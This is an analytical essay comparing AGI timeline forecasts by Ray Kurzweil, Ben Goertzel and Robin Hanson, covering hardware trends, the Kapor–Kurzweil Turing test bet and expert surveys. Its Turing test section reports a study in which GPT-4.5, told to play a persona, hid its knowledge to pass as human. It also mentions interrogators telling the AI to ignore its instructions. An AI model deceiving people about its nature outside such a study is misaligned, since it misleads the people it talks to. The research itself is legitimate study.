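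Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that brain science gets harder as it advances, because each discovery exposes more complexity underneath. If the data doubled every year but each new step in understanding took twice as much data as the one before, understanding would grow only linearly. After twenty years, researchers would have a million times as much data but would have advanced only twenty steps. Kurzweil replied that the genome, which holds the brain's basic design, contains too little information to specify every connection separately, so the brain must repeat a smaller number of patterns. That makes the problem smaller, but a compact design can still be very hard to understand, and much of what an adult brain can do comes from decades of learning.

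The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a more general objection in *The Singularity Is Far*. Mathematicians eventually proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but even the greatest of them could not have predicted how long it would take. On this view, even if Kurzweil is right that people will build human-level AI, he may have no good grounds for choosing a decade.

Developers instead got their best AI by training neural networks, which are only loosely modelled on brain cells, on enormous quantities of text. Kurzweil sees this as continuous with his plan, because he thinks deep learning is re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought. But engineers didn't need a detailed map of the neocortex to build these networks, so Allen could have been right about brain science and still wrong about AI.

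Cheap computing also made the software problem easier. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil describes the General Problem Solver, a 1959 program that searched for proofs by combining axioms. With ten possible axioms at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 combinations. A computer of that era performed about 100,000 operations per second, so at one combination per operation it would have needed about 30 million years to try them all. The Google machine from 2023 would need about four seconds. Faster hardware thus makes the program practical without a better algorithm. This is the best argument for considering hardware when forecasting the arrival of AGI, though it applies only when someone already has a program that improves with more computing.

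### How long the curve can last

Exponential trends end, and Becker argues that this one is already faltering. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, and engineers have made transistors with dimensions of around 0.3 nanometres, so there is little room left to shrink them. Tsu-Jae King Liu, an engineering dean at Berkeley who sits on Intel's board, told him that the cost per transistor has risen in the most recent generations. Becker also cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that the industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971 to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years. He calls this diminishing returns, the opposite of what Kurzweil's law predicts.

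Kurzweil replies that the transistor is only the latest in a series of technologies. Engineers replaced relays when relays reached their limits, and he expects them to replace transistors too. He uses the word "computronium" for matter that computes as densely as physics allows, and told Science Friday that we are "very, very far from that". He may well be right about the physical limit, but we can't infer from it what will replace the transistor or when.

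The dispute hardly matters for the 2029 forecast. The trend produces only about four doublings between 2023 and 2029, an eighteenfold gain. Even if prices had stopped falling in 2023, a company could have made up the difference by spending 18 times as much.

The dispute matters a great deal for 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, when he expects people to merge with AI and become vastly more intelligent. According to AI Impacts, he predicted in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That is a billionfold gain in about 13 years, which requires a doubling roughly every five months. In 2001 Kurzweil expected the growth rate to keep rising, which would make such a pace possible. But in 2024 he described the line on his chart as "absolutely straight", and along a straight line a billionfold gain would take about 43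 years, putting the Singularity in the 2070s. Kurzweil has also lowered his forecast for the gain in human intelligence. Becker quotes him predicting a billionfold increase by 2045, but in his 2024 book he writes of an increase of many millionfold.

### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stakes at $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

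Turing left many details of his test open, so the two men wrote their own rules, which *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out. Each man chooses one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete against one computer and must be strangers to the judges. Every judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent their life stories. Nobody with a brain implant or genetic enhancement counts as human under the rules.

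The computer must pass in two ways:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the foils.

If the judges give the computer ranks of 4, 3 and 1, its median rank is 3, and it passes the second part if two of the foils have medians of 3 or lower. Even if the judges found all four candidates equally human, the computer would pass only somewhat more than half the time, since it would have the same chance as anyone else of finishing in the top half, with ties counting in its favour. The rules require at least three trials in each session but do not state how many the computer has to win.

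In June 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil said that he had not won his bet, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) recounts that he published a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot to show its failings, and that he expected a long run of dubious claims before a real success.

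### The Turing test that AI has passed

Eleven years later, Jones and Bergen (2025) made a much better claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI on a split screen, then decided which was the person. An interrogator guessing at random would choose the AI as the person half the time.

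| AI | Instructions | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a particular character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 | Play a particular character | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | Convince the interrogator that you are human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Convince the interrogator that you are human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Convince the interrogator that you are human | 21% |

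Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person nearly three times out of four when it played a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang, left out full stops and didn't know much about the world. Kurzweil had predicted that a machine would have to hide its abilities to pass, and the interrogators' reasoning supports this. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that one of the two didn't know something an AI would know.

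The test differed from the one in the bet in several ways.

| | Kapor and Kurzweil's bet | Jones and Bergen's study |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Three, picked by a committee | Students and online workers |
| Length | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes with both at once |
| Human rivals | Three | One |
| Standard | Fool two of three judges, and rank level with or above two of three people | Interrogators can't reliably pick out the person |

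Length is probably the most important difference. The median game had eight messages over 4.2 minutes. At that pace a two-hour interview would have about 230 messages, and the AI would have to keep its life story consistent throughout. Interrogators did best when they made strange remarks or told the AI to ignore its instructions, but few tried either. A judge with two hours could try both many times.

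Expert judges might make less difference. Jones and Bergen found no consistent sign that people who knew more about language models, or used chatbots more often, were better at spotting them. The questions people asked are a bigger reason to doubt what the AI proved. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so GPT-4.5 rarely had to show it could think through a difficult problem. Jones and Bergen say the test measures how humanlike a machine appears, which is not quite the same as intelligence.

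Turing's writing doesn't settle how long the test should last. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the familiar five minutes comes from his prediction of how machines would perform around the year 2000, not from his criterion. AI has since passed in another language community too, in a three-party test in Finland described in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026).

The bet remains open, and no official session is on record. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, responding to Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, have given Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, and its successors can work on a single task for far longer than two hours, so Kapor's best chance of winning may be the ranking rule.

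### How good his record is

Kurzweil often cites his past accuracy, and some of his predictions were impressive. In 1990 he expected a computer to beat the best human chess players by 2000, and one did in 1997. In 1999 he correctly expected military drones to be common within ten years. Becker also mentions a prediction that failed. In 2009 Kurzweil, who is now in his late seventies, expected that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty.

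In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 of his own predictions. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and three wrong. He counted the first two groups as successes, which gave a success rate of 86%. The score depends heavily on what he was willing to call essentially correct, and he was judging his own wording.

Other people have graded his predictions much lower. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, split the 1999 book's predictions into separate statements and asked volunteers to grade them. They judged the predictions for 2009 to be about half right and half wrong. In a second round, some thirty volunteers graded about a hundred predictions for 2019 and found more than half of them false. The lower score is unsurprising because predicting twenty years ahead is harder than predicting ten, but the 2029 forecast comes from the same book and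 was made thirty years ahead.

A success rate also gives every prediction equal weight. Kurzweil could be wrong about dozens of gadgets and right about AI, and on AI he has done better than most of his critics. He recalls that at a Stanford conference held in response to his 1999 forecast, the experts' average estimate for human-level AI was a hundred years. By May 2022, forecasters on Metaculus had moved their estimate to 2029. He also recalls that in October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI expert at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things for a machine to do and estimated that it was at least twenty years away. The following month, Google unveiled a system that could do it.

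### Why he rejects 2026

Kurzweil explained his disagreement with Musk on *Moonshots*, the podcast on which Musk told Peter Diamandis that AGI would arrive in 2026. *Why Ray Kurzweil’s 30-Year Predictions Keep Landing*, an undated summary by the software company TeamDay, quotes his reasoning. He expected 2026 to bring many things that "remind us of AGI", but thought that "we really won't be convinced". He said 2027 or 2028 was possible, and believed that everyone would accept AGI by 2029. In September 2026 ma.hu reported that he still stood by the date, though the article relied on his 2024 book and cited no new interview.

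These remarks suggest that Kurzweil now treats 2029 more as the latest likely date than as his best guess. He had already told Science Friday in 2024 that AGI would "probably" come sooner, but that he saw no reason to change his prediction. Keeping the original year lets him claim thirty years of consistency, and an early arrival would hardly count against him.

He has also made the forecast harder to grade, because universal acceptance depends on public opinion. Many people might still refuse to call a machine intelligent after it had won him the bet, and Kurzweil expects some of this reluctance. He notes that Poggio responded to Google's system by questioning whether describing a picture took real intelligence after all.

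## Ben Goertzel and David Hanson, who date AGI from their own projects

Ben Goertzel also favours 2029, but unlike Kurzweil he is running a project to build AGI. He edited the 2005 book *Artificial General Intelligence*, which popularised the term, and later learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, according to TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*. He now heads SingularityNET, a platform for running AI across many computers with no central owner.

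Goertzel's definition of AGI is demanding. In Koetsier's *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, an interview from early 2024, he described it as a machine with the general intelligence of "a really smart human on their best day". He thought AI might make 80% to 95% of human jobs obsolete without reaching that level, because most paid work repeats what somebody has done before. Such an AI could come close to meeting the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which concerns economically useful tasks, without meeting Goertzel's. He might therefore forecast an earlier date if he used the institute's definition.

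### Ten years, if people really tried

| When Goertzel said it | What he expected | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | A "positive singularity" in ten years, if people really tried | 2016 |
| 2009 | The same, with seven years left | 2016 |
| September 2018 | Human-level AGI, quite possibly within a decade | By 2028 |
| Early 2024 | AGI in three to eight years | 2027 to 2032 |
| 1 March 2024 | AGI, possibly as early as 2027 | 2029 or 2030 most likely |
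| Late 2024 | AGI in three to five years | 2027 to 2029 |
| Around January 2026 | AGI, with 2026 possible but not probable | 2027 or 2028 |
| May 2026 | AGI, perhaps in 2027 and perhaps not until 2032 | 2029 |

Goertzel called his 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". The New Atlantis (2009) reports that at the Singularity Summit conference he said he had only seven years left, and that the ten years had assumed people really tried. He finished by asking for money and C++ programmers. But if AGI takes ten years of serious effort, three years without that effort should still leave ten years to go.

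The podcast host Liron Shapira raised the missed date with Goertzel in an episode that Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* page dates to 19 May 2026. Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* records Goertzel's answer that humanity "certainly didn't" try hard enough. He said the people who controlled the money held back until ChatGPT impressed them, but that governments and trillion-dollar companies are now trying in earnest. On that account, the ten years began when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and will end in late 2032, the latest year he now mentions. The original forecast can't be called wrong before then, and perhaps not afterwards either, because he never specified how much effort would count as really trying.

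His later forecasts had no such condition. In September 2018 he said that human-level AGI "could very well become a reality within the next decade", according to Future Timeline (2018). Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reports the more detailed forecast he gave in March 2024 at a summit in Panama City. Around the start of 2026, he wrote in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* that his best guess was 2027 or 2028.

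Between 2006 and 2018, Goertzel moved his date for AGI about twelve years later, so it remained about a decade away. Since 2018 it has stayed within a year or two of 2028, which is a better record than Musk's over the same period. His date slipped slightly between January and May 2026, but he may not have changed his mind, because he endorsed 2029 while discussing Kurzweil's forecast with Shapira.

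### The survey at his own conference

Goertzel started an annual conference on AGI, and in March 2009 he and two colleagues asked other specialists there when they expected AGI to arrive. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the 21 people who answered. Eleven were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others worked at independent AI organisations or technology companies, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

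The survey asked when AI would reach each of four milestones:

- passing a Turing test
- solving problems as well as a child in the third grade, aged about eight or nine
- doing scientific work worthy of a Nobel prize
- becoming superhuman

For each one, respondents gave a best guess and the years by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident. They then answered again, assuming AGI research received $100 billion a year. Other questions covered the technical approach most likely to work, whether the first AGI would have a body, and the chance that it would harm humanity.

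AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* puts the median dates for a machine passing the Turing test at 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Goertzel had talked about a singularity by 2016, but the typical respondent at his own conference gave less than a 10% chance that a machine would even pass for human in conversation by then. AI Impacts also warns that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about dates. At a 2006 meeting of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, 41% thought computers would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they would never do it.

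GPT-4.5's success in 2025 came 15 years before the median date, but it doesn't settle how accurate the forecast was, because the games lasted five minutes and the survey team had told anyone who asked to imagine an hour-long test.

Respondents agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other three milestones, but they disagreed about the order of those three. One thought that Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test because, as Kurzweil also argued, a machine must hide its abilities to pass the test.

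The answers about money count against Goertzel's claim that a lack of effort was holding AGI back. Extra funding changed the predicted dates by only a few years, although a typing error meant that some respondents considered $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Several thought that a large increase in funding would slow the field down because researchers would become administrators. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) add in *How long until human-level AI?* that respondents were especially sceptical of funding concentrated on a few approaches.

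Investors have since put most of their money into one approach, deep neural networks, which the respondents had advised against. That funding produced the language models that Goertzel now cites as evidence that AGI is close. He seems to have been right that money would matter, and the respondents seem to have been too pessimistic about spending it on one approach.

Goertzel ran a shorter survey with the writer James Barrat at the 2011 conference. Nearly half of the 60 participants expected AGI before 2030, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*.

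### Where the year comes from

In Panama City, Goertzel cited "three lines of converging evidence" for his date: Kurzweil's forecast, the rapid improvement of language models, and his own work on a design called OpenCog Hyperon. Only Kurzweil's forecast gives a specific year. Because Goertzel partly relies on that forecast, his agreement with Kurzweil is weak evidence for 2029.

Goertzel also argues from computing power. IFLScience quotes him as expecting a single computer to match a human brain by 2029 or 2030, and to match all of human society 10 to 15 years after that. Going from one brain to eight billion takes about 33 doublings, so computing power would have to double every four or five months. At the rate on Kurzweil's chart, one doubling every 17 months, 33 doublings would take about 47 years. Goertzel may be assuming that AGI will speed up this growth. He told Shapira that a human-level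 AGI would become significantly superhuman within six to twelve months, first by rewriting its own software and then by improving how factories make chips.

The argument also leaves little time for software. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil allowed about ten years to develop it after the hardware was ready. In Goertzel's retelling, the hardware and AGI both arrive in 2029. That could happen if developers finish the software while the hardware is still catching up, as he thinks they are doing, but a delay in either would then delay AGI.

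Shapira asked how Kurzweil could have known in advance how hard people would try. Goertzel replied that the curves already reflect investors' habit of waiting until a technology works and then pouring money into it. This is a reasonable defence of Kurzweil, but it makes Goertzel's own condition harder to understand. If ordinary investment is enough to produce AGI by 2029, the exceptional effort he now sees should produce it sooner, unless that effort is just part of the ordinary pattern, in which case "really trying" adds nothing to the forecast.

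The progress of language models supports his date less than it first appears. In 2024 he guessed that transformers, the neural networks behind these models, might make up 20% of a finished AGI. He placed himself between people who think language models need only a little improvement and Yann LeCun, who calls them an "off ramp" on the road to AGI. If the other 80% must come from elsewhere, we can't infer much from fast progress on language models about when the rest will be ready.

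### What Hyperon is supposed to add

OpenCog is an open-source project to build human-level AI, and Info-Tech Research Group describes Goertzel as the project's principal architect. Hyperon, the current version, combines several kinds of AI in one system and has its own programming language, MeTTa. One component is a language model, which Goertzel calls a "knowledge oracle" that the main system would consult.

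The other components are there to make up for what he thinks language models do badly.

| What language models lack, in his view | What he would add |
|---|---|
| Reliable reasoning over many steps | Logic programs, which work by explicit rules |
| Creativity | Evolutionary learning, which mutates and combines earlier attempts |
| Lasting memory of facts and events | A knowledge base that holds several kinds of memory |
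| Ideas grounded in reality | An agent with a body and goals, which knows who it is and whom it is dealing with |
| Learning while in use | Better learning algorithms |

Companies freeze a language model after training it because further training can erase what it has learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The model can use what a user tells it during a conversation, but its network doesn't change. A brain, by contrast, learns while it thinks. Goertzel doesn't believe that AGI will come from frozen models, or that more computing power alone will solve the forgetting problem.

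If someone asked a finished Hyperon to design a better battery, the language model could supply what chemists have published. Evolutionary learning could generate thousands of variations on known materials, and the logic programs could rule out those that break a known law of chemistry. The results would go into the shared knowledge base, where every component could use them on the next problem. Goertzel had already described this arrangement in his 2009 talk, where he called it "cognitive synergy".

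Goertzel acknowledges that AI companies have since added some of the same things to their language models, including external memory, code interpreters and programs that check mathematical proofs. Some 600,000 lines of code from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, were also accidentally released, and he describes them as full of "neural-symbolic hackery", meaning a mixture of neural networks and explicit rules. He takes this as support for combining methods, though he says the companies don't go far enough. It could equally mean that a language model with the right additions will reach AGI without Hyperon.

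### How the project and its predictions have fared

Goertzel expected to have an AGI prototype in early 2025. In an undated interview with UX Magazine, he said that Hyperon's language, database and system for spreading work across machines were robust enough to run at scale. He planned to spend the coming year scaling up a prototype AGI and improving the tools for outside programmers. So his team had a prototype of some kind, but the word can mean anything from a rough demonstration to a nearly finished machine. In early 2026 he still listed Hyperon as one of several approaches people were pursuing, and in May he told Shapira that his team and others had "prototyped and experimented with" the missing abilities, but he did not describe a working AGI in either statement.

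His predictions about other people's AI have been mixed. In July 2020, Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* quoted an interviewer's summary of his view that deep neural networks would stop making much progress fairly soon, setting off an AGI revolution. A revolution in funding and ambition did come, but it happened because deep neural networks kept improving. He also told Koetsier that he had not foreseen how much of the economy AI could affect before reaching AGI.

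He did better on mathematics. At the start of 2026 he expected AI to contribute to long-standing open problems, possibly including the Millennium Prize problems. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI said that an internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November. Anthropic found it with its Claude model.

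These successes count against his claim that language models only recombine what people have fed into them. In September he told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But a system that tries enough combinations and checks each one may not need a creative spark to prove a great theorem. If so, the part of Hyperon meant to supply creativity may be less necessary than he thinks.

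Even a finished Hyperon might not settle whether Goertzel's date was right. The AGI Society, which he leads, concluded in the same September report that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". It was responding to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who had declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who thought so too. Goertzel would face the same difficulty if he announced in 2029 that Hyperon was as intelligent as a really smart human on a good day.

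### David Hanson's robots

Goertzel was also chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, David Hanson's company, whose robot Sophia can mimic social behaviour. He told TechRadar that the AI behind the company's robots, unlike ChatGPT, was originally meant to form a rich emotional and social relationship with the person in front of it. Hyperon's planned agent has a similar purpose and is supposed to know who it is and whom it is talking to.

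In a paper from around 2018, Hanson forecast the development of humanlike robots in stages up to 2045, the year Kurzweil gives for the Singularity. Those stages are hard to compare with Goertzel's dates because humanlike robots could arrive before AGI or long after it. A robot can look and act convincingly human with very little intelligence, but it also needs motors, skin, batteries and a sense of balance, which could take longer to develop than AGI.

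### What a builder can know

Someone who has spent decades on a design knows which parts work, which failed and what to do next. Goertzel can say more precisely than Musk what today's AI lacks, and his list of missing abilities is useful even to people who doubt his date. He is much less able to estimate how long the remaining work will take, because delays may come from problems nobody has encountered yet.

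He learned this as a teenager, when he tried to write AI programs on an Atari computer with 16 kilobytes of memory and found that an idea that seems certain to work "doesn't work at all" once coded. He concluded that people don't solve problems the way they think they do. In Panama City he allowed for "unknown unknowns" and said that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits, its basic units of information.

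A design with many parts is especially likely to run late. Suppose Hyperon needs four new components and a way to make them work together, and each of these five jobs has an 80% chance of being done by 2029. If the chances are independent, the chance that all five are done by then is 0.8^5, or about 33%. A builder who is fairly confident about each job can therefore be too confident about the whole project.

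Goertzel told Koetsier that the field has no full theory of general intelligence comparable to the aerodynamics that aircraft designers use. Even with aerodynamics, he said, engineers need wind tunnels to find out whether a machine will fly. Without a full theory of intelligence, he can't calculate how much each new component will add or how many more he will need.

He also has reasons to prefer an early date. He told the audience in 2009 that his organisations needed money and programmers. A project that might finish in three years attracts both more easily than one that might take thirty. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up AI research everywhere, he said yes, because he expected to reach AGI before the big companies anyway.

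His forecast doesn't depend on that, however, because it covers AGI built by anyone. If Hyperon were delayed but a large company reached AGI in 2029 mainly by enlarging its language models, Goertzel would still be right about the year, even though he had expected a different design to succeed. He told Shapira that either route would fit Kurzweil's curve.

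## Robin Hanson's forecasts from economic history and past AI progress

Robin Hanson was once as hopeful about early AGI as Goertzel. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about some dramatic AI demonstrations, concluded that machines would soon out-think people, and left for Silicon Valley, where he did AI research for nine years. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated reply to a magazine's question, he writes that he was "quite wrong". He adds that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that many people take each new round as a sign that human-level AI will arrive soon.

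Hanson now prefers the outside view, forecasting from how similar cases went rather than from the details of the present one. He has applied it to the growth of the world economy and to the pace of past AI research, and the two forecasts are more than a century apart.

### Eras of economic growth

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides history into eras of hunting, farming and industry. World output doubles at regular intervals within each era, and it doubles much faster in each new era. Hanson fitted this model to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years.

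He tried two versions. The simple version adds up the output from each way of growing, but it needs an extra, unnamed era after 1730 to fit the data. The version he preferred combines the output of an old era, *x*, with that of a new one, *y*, using a standard economic formula:

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

The higher the number *a*, the more abruptly one era gives way to the next, and a value near zero means a very slow transition. Hanson's best fit for the start of farming was 2.4, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry it was 0.094, perhaps because industry and farming helped each other.

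| Era | Doubling time (preferred version) | Became dominant | Doubling time (simple version) | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | | | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 15 years | 1903 |

To forecast the next era, Hanson assumed that it would speed up growth by about as much as the earlier ones had. In his preferred version, output doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so the next doubling time would be somewhere between these two figures:

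329 ÷ 246 ≈ 1.3 weeks

329 ÷ 144 ≈ 2.3 weeks

The simple version gives a much wider range, from about 18 days to four years.

Hanson dated the transition similarly, by assuming that the industrial era would produce as much growth as an earlier era had. He also included, for comparison, the 550 million years in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

| Method | Dates based on earlier economic eras | Date based on brain growth |
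|---|---|---|
| Simple version | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Preferred version, comparing growth in total output | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Preferred version, comparing growth in each era's own contribution | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Hanson concluded that a dramatic change was likely within a century. In June 1998 he had published two other estimates. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he expected the transition within about 50 years. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, he put it about a century and a half away, or around 2150. That essay relies on a theory of investment in which human impatience keeps growth slow until returns become so high that only the world's wealth limits how much people invest.

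The growth model contains no AI, so it gives a date for faster growth without identifying the cause. Hanson suggests the cause could be machines that replace human labour. In his magazine piece, he explains that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, so factories that could make everything they needed would double the economy every few months. They can't do this today because they need workers, and the human population takes decades to double. If factories could make human-level AI, that limit would disappear.

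### What so few eras can support

Three eras contain only two changes of pace, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an era. Hanson assumes that each new era is like a random draw from the same distribution. On that assumption, the chance that the next value falls between the smallest and largest of *n* earlier values is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is one in three for two values and one in two for three. So even if all his assumptions are right, the odds are two to one that the transition will fall outside the eight years between 2067 and 2075.

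Hanson tested the model by refitting it to data up to 1900. The simple version then forecast that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the arrival of the industrial era at 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model's timing was less reliable than its growth rates.

The growth forecasts have also been inaccurate. In the preferred version, the economy of 2020 is halfway through the transition from farming to industry, so its growth rate is the average of the two eras' rates, and output should double about every 12 or 13 years. Hanson puts the actual doubling time since 1980 at 24 years in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias.

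Hanson's data for the earliest periods are sparse. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy credits him as the first to examine economic output over such a long period, but most of Hanson's figures come from the economist Brad De Long, who inferred output from population. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had two population estimates, one of about 10,000 people two million years ago and one of about 500,000 people roughly 750,000 years ago.

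Growth may have accelerated continuously instead of jumping between separate eras, as Holden Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Hanson tried a smoothly accelerating curve, but it fitted much worse than his own model, with an average error of 10% compared with less than 2%. It also reached infinite output in 2004. An earlier curve of this kind, fitted to population by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in 1960, put doomsday on Friday, 13 November 2026.

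Two or three transitions are therefore enough to support the claim that growth has sped up enormously before and could do so again, but not to choose between 2032 and 2120. Hanson himself seems to have been unsure how strong the evidence is. In one version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he finds it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change will come within a century, while in the abstract of another version he writes that history "weakly suggests" it.

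### Five to ten per cent in twenty years

Hanson's other method concerns AI directly. In 2012, after presenting a paper at a conference on probability in AI, he considered how far the field had come in the previous twenty years. The demonstration that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges found 26.7% of the sentences true, and thought that 7.9% described something important in the video. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that his area had covered 5% to 10% of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability, without speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. If progress continues at the same pace, the whole journey takes:

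20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years

20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

Counting 200 to 400 years from 1992 puts the arrival of human-level ability between 2192 and 2392. Hanson himself concluded more loosely that there was probably at least a century to go, "and maybe a great many centuries".

Over the next five years he asked other experts he met the same question. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers. The last column of this selection extrapolates from each answer, assuming progress continues at a steady pace.

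| Researcher | Year asked | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Human level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings | 2013 | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Before 1993 |
| Claire Cardie | 2013 | Language | 20% | 2093 |
| Murray Shanahan | 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 2192 |
| Henry Kautz | 2016 | Language | 10% | 2196 |
| Melanie Mitchell | 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 2392 |
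| Jeff Legault | 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 2396 |
| Aaron Dollar | 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | After 3994 |
| Thore Husfeldt | 2017 | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | After 5997 |

In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, the median of all the answers is 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. Mitchell's answer also works out to 372 years, which is 400 years minus the 20 that had passed when Hanson asked her and the eight between then and 2020. Using the median means counting AI as human-level once half the subfields are. Hanson thinks most of them would need to reach human level, which would take even longer.

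Hanson asked people to judge each subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise they might choose areas that had become prominent because they had made good progress. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves out abilities that nobody was working on at the start, and AI Impacts notes that some subfields important to AGI may not exist yet.

### The same question in a larger survey

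Hanson's sample was small and informal. Open Philanthropy described it as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". According to Peter McCluskey's blog, Bayesian Investor, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained that Hanson preferred it to more rigorous surveys because its results suited his views.

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers a similar question, but about the whole time each had worked in a subfield. Their answers, especially those of newcomers, implied much earlier dates.

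| Respondents | Number | Median time from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | About 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |

The last row follows a suggestion Hanson made by email in February 2020. He pointed out that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested that AI Impacts limit its sample in the same way. This difference in sampling accounts for part of the gap, though eight people are too few to say how much.

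Hanson trusts veteran AI researchers because they have seen more kinds of problems. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he says that someone new to the field might see the program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go and think that artificial general intelligence is near. A veteran, he says, can list all the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than real life.

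Accelerating progress could also explain the gap. Suppose a subfield covers 5% of the distance to human level in ten years and another 15% in the next ten. A veteran of twenty years reports 20% and, at that average pace, expects to wait another 80 years. A colleague who joined halfway through saw the field cover 15 of the remaining 95 points in ten years, which implies a wait of about 53 more. Both reports are accurate, but the colleague's forecast will be closer if the recent pace continues and further off if it drops back to the twenty-year average.

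Researchers asked directly when human-level AI will arrive also give early dates. Grace (2015) noted in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that these dates were typically thirty or forty years away, while the same kind of expert reported to Hanson only 5% or 10% progress in twenty years. She suggested that Hanson might have happened to ask about slow subfields or to ask people who were hard to impress.

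Hanson thinks people become overconfident about distant, abstract events because they forget the messy details. He points out that researchers give much later dates when asked when most people will lose their jobs, although a machine that does everything more cheaply than people ought to take those jobs. This is good evidence that the direct answers are unreliable, but it doesn't show that his own question is better. In the 2016 survey, the direct question about HLMI and the question about past progress both gave a median of 2056.

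### Whether progress is steady

Hanson's calculation assumes that AI will keep progressing at its past average pace. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating. In Hanson's own sample, four of the nine people who answered (44%) said the same, while three reported a steady pace and two a slowdown.

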